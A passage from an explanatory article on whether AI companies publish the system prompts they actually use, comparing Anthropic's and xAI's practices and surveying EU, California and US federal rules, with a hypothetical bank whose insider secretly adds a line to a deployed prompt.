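|---|---|---|
| Covers | One version of the core prompt for Claude's website and apps | Grok on its website and on X, and text added to requests through the API |
| Leaves out | Versions used with web search; prompts for the API | In July 2025, passages that xAI blamed for antisemitic posts |
| Kept current? | Dated entries, with new ones for new models | In September 2026, last changed in November 2025 |
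| Can outsiders confirm it is in use? | No | No |

Anthropic acknowledges in *System prompts* that it publishes only one version of the core prompt for current models, which is used in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use unpublished versions. Willison noticed in 2025 that the published text also left out the descriptions of Claude's tools. These gaps make it difficult to check for tampering, because an extracted prompt that differs from the published one may be another legitimate version.

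The dated entries are still useful. Willison had a coding agent turn them into a line-by-line history of changes, which he used in April 2026 to describe what Anthropic changed between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. By then he was calling Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the prompts for its chat products. xAI's prompts were still online but hadn't changed for five months, so he may no longer have counted them. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index praises Anthropic's "continuous industry-leading transparency".

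Neither company gives users a way to confirm that its published prompt is the one it uses, though attestation could provide one. Users have more options when the software runs on their own computers. Willison, for example, read Claude Code's system prompt by intercepting the text it sent from his machine. With a website, the company adds the prompt on its own servers, so a user has to extract it from the model or run the comparison tests described earlier.

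If the bank published its forty-line prompt by copying each release by hand, as xAI did, the product manager's extra line would not appear in the published copy. The bank should instead have its release software publish the prompt and deploy the same file. Willison recommended this kind of automatic publication to xAI in July 2025.

### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring disclosure of a prompt. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Measure 7.1 of the code's safety and security chapter, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, requires a Model Report that includes the system prompt and explains how the model should rank conflicting instructions.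 Under the same chapter, developers should also protect model weights from insiders, for example by checking the backgrounds of staff who can access them.

The Model Report goes to the EU's AI Office, not to the public. The chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models, so it doesn't cover a prompt that the bank writes for a model it rents. Measure 7.1 also doesn't require developers to notify the office each time a prompt changes.

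California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, addresses insiders more directly. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. It also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. But developers have to report unauthorized changes to weights as a critical safety incident only if the changes cause death or injury, and the duty to protect weights doesn't cover a live product's prompt.

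The US executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, issued in July 2025, bars vendors from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into the language models they sell to federal agencies, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures. The order sets no rules on insider threats, and its ban doesn't cover commercial bias, such as a preference for a bank's own funds.

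None of these three measures would require the bank to tell its customers about the forty-first line. Rules on financial advice or consumer protection might, but they apply to the advice itself, so a regulator would first have to notice that the model's answers had changed.
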